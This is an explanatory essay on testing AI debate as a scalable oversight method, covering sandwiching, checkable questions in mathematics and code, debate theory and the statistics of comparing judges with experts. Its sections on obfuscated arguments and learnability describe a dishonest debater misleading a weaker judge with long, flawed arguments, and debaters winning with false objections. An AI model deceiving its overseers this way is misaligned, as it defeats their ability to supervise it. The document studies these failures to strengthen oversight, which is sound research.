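# Testing AI Debate on Mathematics, Code and Other Checkable Questions Where Experts Disagree

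## Why expert agreement cannot score a method meant to beat experts

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and gives a verdict. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise AI systems that are better than their supervisors at a task. Language models are commonly trained by having people rate their answers and adjusting the model towards the answers they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training rewards both equally. Researchers hope that an opponent with an incentive to find the flaw in a wrong answer will find it and show it to the judge.

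### The debate game and its usual comparison

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner over many games. After training, a user can skip the debate and read only the opening answer, because a system that has learned to win should open with an answer that survives attack.

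"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate earlier would have missed the passport problem or Bob's answer to it. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge needs only to assess the last disputed point, without a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

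All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. One of their worries is that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat.

Another example comes from the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, is good. But the novice can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move to the end and count the score. The novice doesn't need to ask a professional player, who is also weaker than the program. Most questions that people would like to put to an AI system have no such score, so researchers who test debate have had to find an answer key elsewhere.

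In the original game, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may argue for the same answer. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one, so that someone always argues for the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, the baseline that most later experiments use. A single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In experiments, the consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found judges more accurate after debate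 than after consultancy on every task they tried, but added that this assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the result amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Comparing debate with the judge working alone is a more demanding test. Both comparisons measure accuracy, so somebody must already know the right answers.

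### Scoring against experts

The standard solution is an experimental design called sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested taking a model whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people, then looking for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with professional software engineers as the standard. People who know very little physics might do the same for a model that answers physics questions.

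*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the suggestion into a protocol. The non-experts work with the model for as long as they like, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have got the model to perform reliably. The experts take part only after that, to grade the result. To simplify a first trial, the researchers used the answer keys of two existing question sets in place of the experts.

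On specialised exam questions, people working alone answered 57.2% correctly, and the model alone reached 65.6% with the best prompting method the researchers tried. People who could question the model reached 75.4%, and the published estimate for experts was 90%. On questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer, the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 66.9%, 76.8% and 93.5%. The trial was small (four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group), but the design worked because the gap between novices and experts was wide and the score measured how much of it the assistance closed.

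Bowman and colleagues write that the experts' evaluation in the full protocol "represents an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal". That assumption is sensible when the supervisors are novices, but under it every departure from the experts counts as a shortfall, even one that is right. An answer that counts as correct because most experts give it is a consensus label. A test that uses consensus labels can show that a method reaches the experts' level, but not that it exceeds it.

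Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the experts' agreed answer is right on 80 of them. A judge who has read a debate on every question is right on 78 of those 80 and on 17 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 95%. Scored by agreement with the experts, it gets only 81%, because it matches them on the 78 questions that both get right and the 3 that both get wrong. A second judge who ignores the debates and copies the experts scores 100% on agreement, although it is right on only 80 questions.

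| Judge | Right where experts are right (of 80) | Right where experts are wrong (of 20) | True accuracy | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the debates | 78 | 17 | 95% | 81% |
| Copies the experts | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Makes no errors | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

Of the first two judges, the worse one scores comfortably higher against consensus labels, so anyone using those labels to choose between them would pick it. In the last row, a judge who makes no errors scores slightly below the judge who makes five, so the final improvement in accuracy appears as a small decline in score.

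A judge who agrees with the experts on 81 of 100 questions could have a true accuracy as low as 61% or as high as 99%. With two possible answers per question, the judge would score 81 by being right on 61 of the 80 questions the experts got right and none of the 20 they got wrong, or by being right on all 80 and on 19 of the 20. Accuracy is even harder to infer when questions have more than two possible answers, because a judge can then disagree with the experts and still be wrong.

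Consensus labels can still be useful. In a two-answer test, agreement and true accuracy can differ by at most the share of questions that the experts get wrong. If the experts are right on 99 questions in 100, the two scores are within a point of each other, and the choice hardly matters for judges who start at 57%. It matters once the judges are nearly as accurate as the experts, or once the questions are hard enough that the experts often err, and these are the cases where debate is meant to help. If a developer used agreement as the training reward, the debaters in the example would lose reward for each of the 17 questions on which they led the judge to the right answer against expert opinion.

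A formal result in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows the same asymmetry. It treats an evaluation as a comparison between the distinctions an examinee can draw and those its evaluator can draw. Exhaustive questioning will expose an examinee that draws coarser distinctions than its evaluator, but one that draws finer distinctions can pass for an equal. For debate, this suggests that expert graders can recognise a judge who falls short of them, but cannot use their own opinions to recognise one who has overtaken them.

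Cotra recognised this limit. If a procedure works across several fields and for people at several levels of ability, without using anything from the experts, she sees no particular reason why it should stop working when the model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This argument is fair and may be correct, but it is an extrapolation, and it depends on the experiments having picked out the right procedure. Near the experts' level, scoring by consensus labels favours procedures that reproduce the experts' mistakes.

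Researchers still score methods against experts, sometimes for good reason. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-experts who specify software come to the results expert supervision would achieve. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) validates automated judges of political content by how well they match expert consensus on source quality and neutrality, and reports that they match it about as well as experts agree with one another. For neutrality ratings, there may be nothing to measure except informed opinion.

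In debate experiments on factual matters, by contrast, experts stand in for the truth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, using labels that experts had established from scientific journal articles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it on true and false statements they wrote themselves about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about. Both studies test whether debate moves non-experts towards what informed people already know. That is useful to find out, but neither design could have shown a judge correcting the informed people.

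### A check in place of a consensus label

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines the error of a debate as the distance between its outcome and the true answer, a definition that does not depend on expert opinion. An experiment needs a way to find the true answer without relying on experts. A check provides this by settling a question with a proof, a test run or a computation instead of an expert's opinion. Counting the score at the end of a game of Go is such a check. Researchers can record what the experts think, hold the debate before a judge who has not seen the result of the check, and then score both the experts and the judge against that result. In the example above, this would reveal the judge's 15-point lead over the experts.

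Cotra suggested a similar test for when models outperform everyone: train one stock-picking model on the judgments of the best analysts, made with whatever assistance is available, train another on what prices actually did over the following year, and compare the two. She was uneasy about relying on outcomes for long, since a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the instruments that record them. Proofs and computations don't require a year's wait, but they cover a narrower range of questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that methods that do well in experiments like theirs may do so only in domains where the true answer is available, and a test that relies on checking answers is limited to those domains.

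Expert opinion can fail as an answer key in three ways, and they call for different handling.

If six out of ten experts say yes and four say no, a consensus label counts the four as wrong only because they were outvoted. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long and two debaters who disagree about whether Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, is a mistake. If two groups of mathematicians had the same disagreement, a proof of the lemma in a formal language, where a program verifies every step, would settle it for one side and a counterexample would settle it for the other, but failing to find either would leave the question open.

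Experts may also agree and be wrong, as on the 20 questions in the example. The consensus label is then false, and a poll can't reveal the error because experts can be just as unanimous when they are right. Suppose every reviewer on a team approves code that decides whether a date is valid. Someone then runs it on 29 February 2100, a day that will not exist, and the code accepts it, which shows that the whole team was wrong. To find such cases on purpose, researchers have to run checks on matters that nobody disputes, which is tedious and mostly turns up nothing. The worry about popular falsehoods is also most serious in these cases, because the judge is likely to share the mistaken belief.

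Finally, experts may be unable to decide in the time available, which leaves the question without a label. Dropping such questions is easy, but it removes the items on which people most need help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that cut across specialties, where no single expert can supply the right answer but each can reliably rule out some option. Its method estimates a model's performance from those exclusions, so it still depends on the experts being right about what they exclude. Computation can settle some questions without relying on expert judgment. For example, a number theorist with pencil and paper may be unable to determine in an afternoon whether there are more than 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The simplest textbook approximation gives about 72,400, which is far too low. The logarithmic integral is more accurate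 and gives about 78,600, but that is too close to 78,500 to settle the question. An ordinary laptop can count the primes in under a second and get the exact total, 78,498.

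## What theory says about debating proofs and computations

A long computation or proof is hard to check as a whole, but any single step is easy to check. Two debaters who disagree about the result must also disagree about some step, and a judge who can find that step needs to check only that step.

### Halving a disputed computation

Suppose a program counts the primes from 1 to 1,048,576 by testing each number in turn and keeping a running total. This takes 1,048,576 steps, and the correct total is 82,025. Alice claims it is 82,026 because she counted 294,409, which isn't prime, and Bob disputes her total. The judge can test one number but doesn't have time to test them all.

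In the first round Alice must state the running total at the halfway point, 524,288. Her error comes before that point, so she says 43,391 instead of the correct 43,390. Bob rejects her figure, and the dispute narrows to the first half. Alice then correctly gives the total at 262,144 as 23,000, and Bob accepts it, so the error lies between 262,144 and 524,288. Each round halves the stretch in dispute, and because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power 20, a single number remains after 20 rounds. That number is 294,409, which Alice says adds one to the total. Bob replies that it equals 37 × 7,957, and the judge does one multiplication and rules for Bob.

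Alice could not have won by giving a different figure for the halfway point. If she had said 43,390, Bob could have challenged the second half instead, where her final total would have been one prime too high. If her original claim had been true, she could have answered correctly in every round and won at the last step, whichever half Bob challenged.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting primes and for long simulations. It carries over to proofs if the prover states what the first half establishes and the opponent chooses which half to attack. For most programs, Alice has to state everything the program holds in memory at the midpoint, which is more than one number. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the judge's work in such a game grows with the program's memory but only with the logarithm of its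 running time. In a second version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names the one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This version uses cross-examination, which lets the judge and the debaters question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another.

Both versions need an honest debater who can find the error. Bob can do that here because he can run the program himself.

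### Certificates and alternating arguments

The factor 37 is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that settles a question once somebody verifies it. The standard example in computer science is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of values to a formula's yes-or-no variables makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment can take a very long time, but a judge who receives one can check it by substituting the values. A counterexample to a conjecture often works the same way. One model can present such evidence without an opponent, so no debate is needed.

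For other questions, no one knows of a short certificate. Suppose Alice claims that some program of at most 50 lines solves a certain problem correctly on every input of up to 100 digits. She can show the judge the program, but the judge can't tell from reading it that it never fails. If it does fail on some input, Bob can present that input. Alice's claim has the form "there is a program such that, for every input, it works", so Alice takes a turn to choose the program and Bob takes a turn to choose the input. A claim that the first player can force a win in a board game alternates between "there is" and "for every" many more times: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game.

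The main theorem of Irving and colleagues concerns questions with many such alternations. It covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal play in a debate of moderate length gives the right answer. A judge is fast if its running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). A fast judge who only inspects an answer and its supporting evidence can handle the questions with short certificates, the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

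The theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and they do not expect practical learning methods to reach all of PSPACE.

In theory, exactly defined questions do not require a second debater. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE by answering a designed series of questions. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, that result fails in general once some of the steps depend on a source that the judge can only consult, such as human opinion. Competition between two provers still helps in those cases. The theoretical case for an opponent therefore rests on questions that involve human judgment. Researchers test debate on mathematics and code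 in their place because they can find out the answers.

### Keeping the check from the judge

If the judge in the prime-counting example had a laptop, it could count the primes and ignore both debaters. A useful test item therefore needs an answer that the researchers can check but the judge can't check during the debate. The judge must still be able to check a single step, because the halving game ends with one. For example, a judge might have a pocket calculator but no way to run the program.

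Items with short certificates need separate treatment. The faulty date-checking code that accepts 29 February 2100 would make a poor debate item if the judge could run it on one date. A critic who found that date would win at once, and the result would measure the critic's skill at finding bugs but show little about whether the judge can follow an argument. Certificates also tend to exist on only one side, because a single input can prove a program wrong but not right. Researchers could record whether either side of each item has a short certificate and report the two groups separately. Otherwise, a high score may come mostly from items on which one model alone would have done just as well.

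### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which arose when people debated physics questions under rules of this kind. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false.

Their mathematical illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly found the two factors, but a fast test can show, without finding them, that the number is not prime. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that it is prime and divides her claim into two halves, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one half is false but can't say which, because anyone who could always tell would be able to factor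 the number. Halving again doesn't help. The moves are the same as in the prime-counting game, but Bob can no longer work out the midpoint for himself. If he picks a half at random each time, he will almost certainly end at a stretch that contains no factor, and Alice will win.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that verifying the fast test is easy, so that a failure to find an error means more in one case than in the other. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater can choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat this many times. The resulting argument contains several false assumptions, but the debater need not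 know which they are. Honest arguments looked similar. Their partial examples of these already contained about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed 99% confidence in a single claim for the honest side to win.

This is a serious objection to the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with debaters of limited power, one can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Either the argument is short enough, or it is robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it. (They had already found remedies for some simpler tricks, such as true statements framed to mislead.)

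Researchers could test for this problem directly in mathematics. They could take false statements for which they have counterexamples and have one model write long arguments for those statements. They would tell the honest debater that the statement is false but withhold the counterexample, since it would act as a certificate. In half of the debates, they would also reveal which step of the argument is wrong. If judges did well when the debater knew the wrong step and badly when it did not, the difference would measure the damage from obfuscation.

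### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by requiring the complete argument. Alice must be able to write out a full record of her reasoning that a patient human could verify from beginning to end. Bob reads all of it and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly-efficient" means that the debate limits the effort of both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The result also holds when Alice must first propose a solution and then justify it. Her claim about RSA-2048 fails under these rules because a full record would have to rule out candidate factors more than 300 digits long, and she could never finish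 writing it.

The drawback is the length of the record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's computation may be short while the version a human could judge is far too long to produce. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the AI's, a computation that took the AI 10,000 steps would take a trillion in the human version.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how a human would judge any step. When human judgments vary from one occasion to the next, it further requires that changing the chance of approval at every step by at most some small amount changes the chance of the final outcome by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K. K can be small when the debate is about weighing many studies, but in a proof where every step must hold, it is about the number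 of steps. For example, a reader who approves each sound step 99.9% of the time would approve all the steps of a sound 1,000-step proof only 37% of the time. For such a proof, the guarantee requires more human judgments than reading the whole proof would.

Code is a weak test of these assumptions because a computer can record every step of a program's run and check any of them consistently. Proofs in ordinary prose are a better test. Researchers could see whether a model that gives the right answer can also write a complete argument, and whether an opponent who reads all of it finds a planted error. They could also run the same debates twice, with a person judging the disputed step in one version and a proof checker in the other, to measure how much unreliable judging reduces accuracy.

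### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to dividing up the argument but change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then chooses one to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she gains in proportion to the size of his error. In the last round, human judgment determines that error.

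With RSA-2048, Bob can say that exactly one of the two halves contains the smaller factor, with a 50% chance for each. Alice cannot show that either figure is unreasonable without finding the factor herself, so her obfuscation barely helps her. The rules now require Alice to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw in her argument.

But the same defence also works against some honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct proof of 100 steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the whole proof no chance. Alice knows that every step is right, but on any one of them she can show only that Bob is off by one percentage point. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have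 a limited effect on the conclusion. This limit is called ρ (rho). If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works and the claim is that a majority do, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. ρ is 2 for a claim that needs both of its halves to be right, and 100 for one that needs all of its 100 steps.

Protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on stability, but it holds on average over many questions and may fail on any one of them. It also allows Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. For any fixed prover, the proof constructs a suitable Bob using a procedure that consults the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find him some other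 way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) keep the stability condition and simplify the game. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob may object that the split is too sensitive to single errors, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise, he draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. If Alice's answer is wrong, a debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

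This greatly reduces the work for stable arguments. Suppose an argument has three levels of majority votes, each over 99 subclaims of which about two-thirds are true. It has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but debate catches a false answer at least once in about 64 debates on average. For the halving game, ρ is 2 and d is 20, so the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer is 1 in 1,048,576, the same as from checking one step at random.

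Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking it questions. This condition doesn't hold for steps in formal mathematics, because anyone can read the rules a program uses to verify them. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi, who show that one prover without an opponent is enough for some computations, including those that still give the right result when a small share of the judgments are wrong. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for the vaguer ones.

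Proofs that depend on every step thus fit the stability condition poorly, which makes them useful for testing how much the condition matters. Under prover-estimator debate, the expected failure is that judges reject valid proofs, so a test needs valid and invalid proofs of similar length and appearance. For the later protocol, researchers could plant one error in proofs of different lengths. A critic that searches at random will find it a tenth as often in 1,000 steps as in 100. If trained critics do much better than that, they have some knowledge of where errors tend to lie, which the theorem does not take into account. Code may fit the stability condition better, because a prover can often support a program with many overlapping tests, so doubt about any one test matters little.

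### Whether debaters can learn to play well

These results all concern whether a good strategy exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether debaters can learn such a strategy from the judge's verdicts. A judge can quickly verify a satisfying assignment, for instance, but that doesn't help a debater find one. In the paper's setup, the debaters face a series of questions, don't know exactly how the judge decides, and never see the correct answers.

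In one of their examples, the same question comes up repeatedly, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument is decisive for the right answer. With the other, the judge accepts whatever the responding debater says. A proposer that starts by guessing has a one-in-four chance of choosing both the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder then concedes, the proposer wins, has no reason to change, and keeps giving the wrong answer. A responder that only wants to minimise its worst-case losses may concede, because in the worst case it loses every round anyway. With a responder that concedes, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong on average. A responder that instead minimises regret (the losses it could have avoided) always objects, and the expected number of wrong answers is then at most 1.5, however long the series lasts.

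In another constructed example, opponents who both minimise regret can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also examine errors by the judge. On some problems where the best cooperating learners would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, a judge who gets k rounds wrong causes every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k false answers add only about k mistakes over a long series. These are worst cases built for a proof, not forecasts for language models, but they give a reason to doubt that a judge who is wrong 2% of the time will produce debaters who are wrong about 2% of the time.

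A test with hidden checks fits this model closely, because the correct answers are recorded but the debaters never see them. Researchers could train debaters on a judge's verdicts alone and use the checks only to count wrong answers. They could reverse a known share of the verdicts, say 1% in one run and 5% in another, to see whether errors grow in proportion or faster. They could also use the recorded answers to see whether a proposer was winning more often without becoming more accurate, or whether a critic had learned to win with false objections.

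## How to measure whether debate did better than the experts

Suppose researchers use the earlier question of whether there are more than 78,500 primes below one million. They write down the question and choose the program that will settle it, but they don't run it yet. They give five number theorists an hour with pencil and paper and ask each for a yes or no and a level of confidence. They store these answers, then hold the debate before a judge who hasn't seen them. After the verdict they run the program, get 78,498, and score the judge and the experts against it.

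The experts need to record their answers and confidence levels before they learn the result, because afterwards they can no longer show what they would have believed without it. The judge needs to decide without seeing those answers, because a judge who knows how the experts voted can copy them. The confidence levels separate firm mistakes from guesses. If the experts were only 55% sure on most of the questions where the judge corrected them, the debate mainly settled questions on which they were almost undecided. Correcting experts who were 95% sure is much stronger evidence for debate.

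Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one, but without debate, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to predict which of two research ideas had done better in published experiments. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority was right on 22 (48.9%), about the same as chance. A language model that the team trained on past results and connected to a paper search was right on 29 (64.4%).

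The individual researchers agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement among conference reviewers. This is weak evidence of a real consensus, because five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, as each person's own toss counts toward the majority. Using the majority's answers as consensus labels would have mislabeled half the pairs.

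### Which experts, and with how much time

The expert majority is the natural baseline for debate because it supplies the consensus label. But a majority can outvote the one person who knows the answer, so a test should also compare debate with the best single expert. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate researcher in each of five topics and got an accuracy of 60.0%. They chose these researchers by their scores on the same pairs, which makes the figure hard to interpret, because if five people guess at random on nine questions, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. A fairer method is to pick the best expert on half of the questions and score that person on the other half.

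The time experts get matters at least as much. The researchers in that study spent an average of 9.1 minutes per answer, and some of them might have done better with a day. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gave its experts the same computing power and hours as the AI systems. It also paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A debate study could give one group of experts as much time as the judge spends on the debate, and another group as much as they want. A judge who beats only the first group has saved expert time, which is useful, but has not gone beyond what experts can find out.

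The result also depends on who counts as an expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks researchers to report the number of participants, their exact field, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It warns that small groups give noisy baselines. In mathematics the exact field can matter a lot, because a topologist may be little better than a good student on a question about primes.

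### What the debate itself contributed

A judge might beat the experts without any help from the debate, so researchers need to know how the same judge does alone and with a single adviser, a format called consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made both comparisons on questions about stories that the judge could not read. They ran consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. To keep debate from winning simply by giving the judge more to read, they allowed the same total amount of text in each format: three arguments of up to 300 words from a consultant, or three of up to 150 words from each debater.

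Consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it because it lacks a critic but doesn't force anyone to argue for something false. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each side but the two never answer each other. It was the strongest baseline in one earlier study. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the judge benefited from hearing both sides and the rebuttals added nothing.

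Open consultancy can score well even when the judge provides no supervision. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. This protocol would score very well on questions current models can solve, because they usually pick the right answer. In a trial on school mathematics problems, one model chose the right side more than 90% of the time. A test therefore needs to include both kinds of consultancy and the answers the debating model gives when nobody questions it. If those answers are more accurate than the experts', a judge who also does better than the experts may only have learned to trust the model.

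### Corrections and overturned answers

Debate can change the experts' score in two ways. It can lead the judge to the right answer where the experts were wrong, and it can lead the judge to a wrong answer where they were right. Let w be the share of questions that the experts get wrong. The correction share, c, is the share of those questions on which the judge is right after the debate. The overturning share, o, is the share of the remaining questions on which the judge is wrong. The judge's accuracy minus the experts' accuracy is then

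gain = wc − (1 − w)o.

If the experts are wrong on 20% of questions and the judge corrects 65% of those errors, it gains 13 points. If it also overturns 5% of the experts' right answers, it loses 4 points, because there are four times as many right answers to overturn. The gain is 9 points. It vanishes when o reaches 16.25%, so a judge who corrects two-thirds of expert errors can still be useless if it also spoils one right answer in six. (The judge who read the debates in the earlier example of 100 questions has a c of 85% and an o of 2.5%.)

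The gain also depends heavily on the field. With c at 65% and o at 5%, debate gains 30 percentage points where experts are wrong half the time, but it does worse than the experts where they are wrong on fewer than about 7% of questions. A result from hard disputes therefore does not apply to routine questions without a new estimate of w. The values of c and o may also change, since expert errors on routine questions could be easier or harder to expose.

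Questions on which the judge agrees with the experts don't affect the gain, because both are right or both are wrong. Researchers who want only the gain can therefore check just the disagreements, which could save a lot of work if each check is a formal proof that takes weeks to write. To find c and o separately, they also need to check the agreements, or at least a random sample of them.

### Why expert errors alone are not enough

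A test built entirely from known expert errors can't show whether debate did better than the experts, even though those are the questions on which debate is supposed to help. If each question has two possible answers, a judge who always contradicts the experts would score 100% on such a test without any debate or knowledge of the subject. On a full set of questions where the experts are 80% accurate, the same judge would be right only 20% of the time. Its c and o would both be 100%, and its gain would be minus 60 points.

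The test needs questions that the experts got right as well as questions they got wrong, and the two kinds should look alike. If all the expert errors concern old conjectures and all the right answers concern recent code, a judge can learn to contradict experts on conjectures and agree with them on code.

The opposite mistake is to remove the questions the experts got wrong. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to get a clean answer key, but it sets w to zero, so debate can at best match those annotators.

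### How many questions a test needs

Expert errors are scarce, so c is usually estimated from few cases. Suppose the experts get 40 of 200 questions wrong and the judge is right on 26 of those 40. The correction share is then 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 80%. Across that interval, the gain would range from 6 to 12 points, even if o were known exactly.

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that this formula underestimates uncertainty. With 100 questions, its intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for 26 out of 40 runs from 49.5% to 77.9%, or a Bayesian interval, which is nearly the same. The choice of formula makes little difference to that score, but it matters for o, the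 share of the experts' right answers that the judge overturns. If a judge overturned none of 160 right answers, the usual formula would put o at exactly zero with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would extend to 2.3%.

In this example, an o of 5% means 8 overturned answers out of 160, with a Wilson interval from 2.6% to 9.6%. As o rises across that range, the gain falls from 11 points to about 5, a spread almost as wide as the one caused by the uncertainty in c. Researchers can also estimate the gain directly from the answers the judge changed, 26 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. This is good evidence that the judge beat the experts, but the gain could be roughly 3 to 15 points.

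Researchers would need about 350 expert errors to estimate c to within 5 points, which means 1,750 questions if experts err on a fifth of them. With five experts per question and 9.1 minutes per answer, that comes to more than 1,300 hours of expert time before any debate takes place. Writing many questions about the same theorem or program doesn't help much, because a judge who misunderstands the theorem will get them all wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters fails in small tests.

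### Single scores for the whole table

The example of 200 questions gives four counts:

| | Experts wrong (40) | Experts right (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge contradicts the experts | 26 | 8 |
| Judge agrees with the experts | 14 | 152 |

Youden's J is the simplest of several common scores that reduce a table like this to one number. It is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms, here c − o, or 0.60. A judge who always contradicts the experts, always copies them or guesses at random gets 0. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend J, or a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for choosing between AI judges, partly because it doesn't change with the mix of questions.

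This is also J's weakness for comparing debate with experts. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items, of which 83 break a rule. One judge catches 63 of the 83 and raises 133 false alarms, and another catches 47 and raises 69. The first judge has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but the second has the higher plain accuracy. They consider the first judge better because they want to compare how often different models break the rule, and the difference a judge measures between models is the true difference multiplied by J. But suppose the 83 items were expert errors and each item a judge flagged counted as a verdict against the experts. The first judge would then lower accuracy by 7 points and the second by 2.2, so keeping the experts' answers would be better than using either judge.

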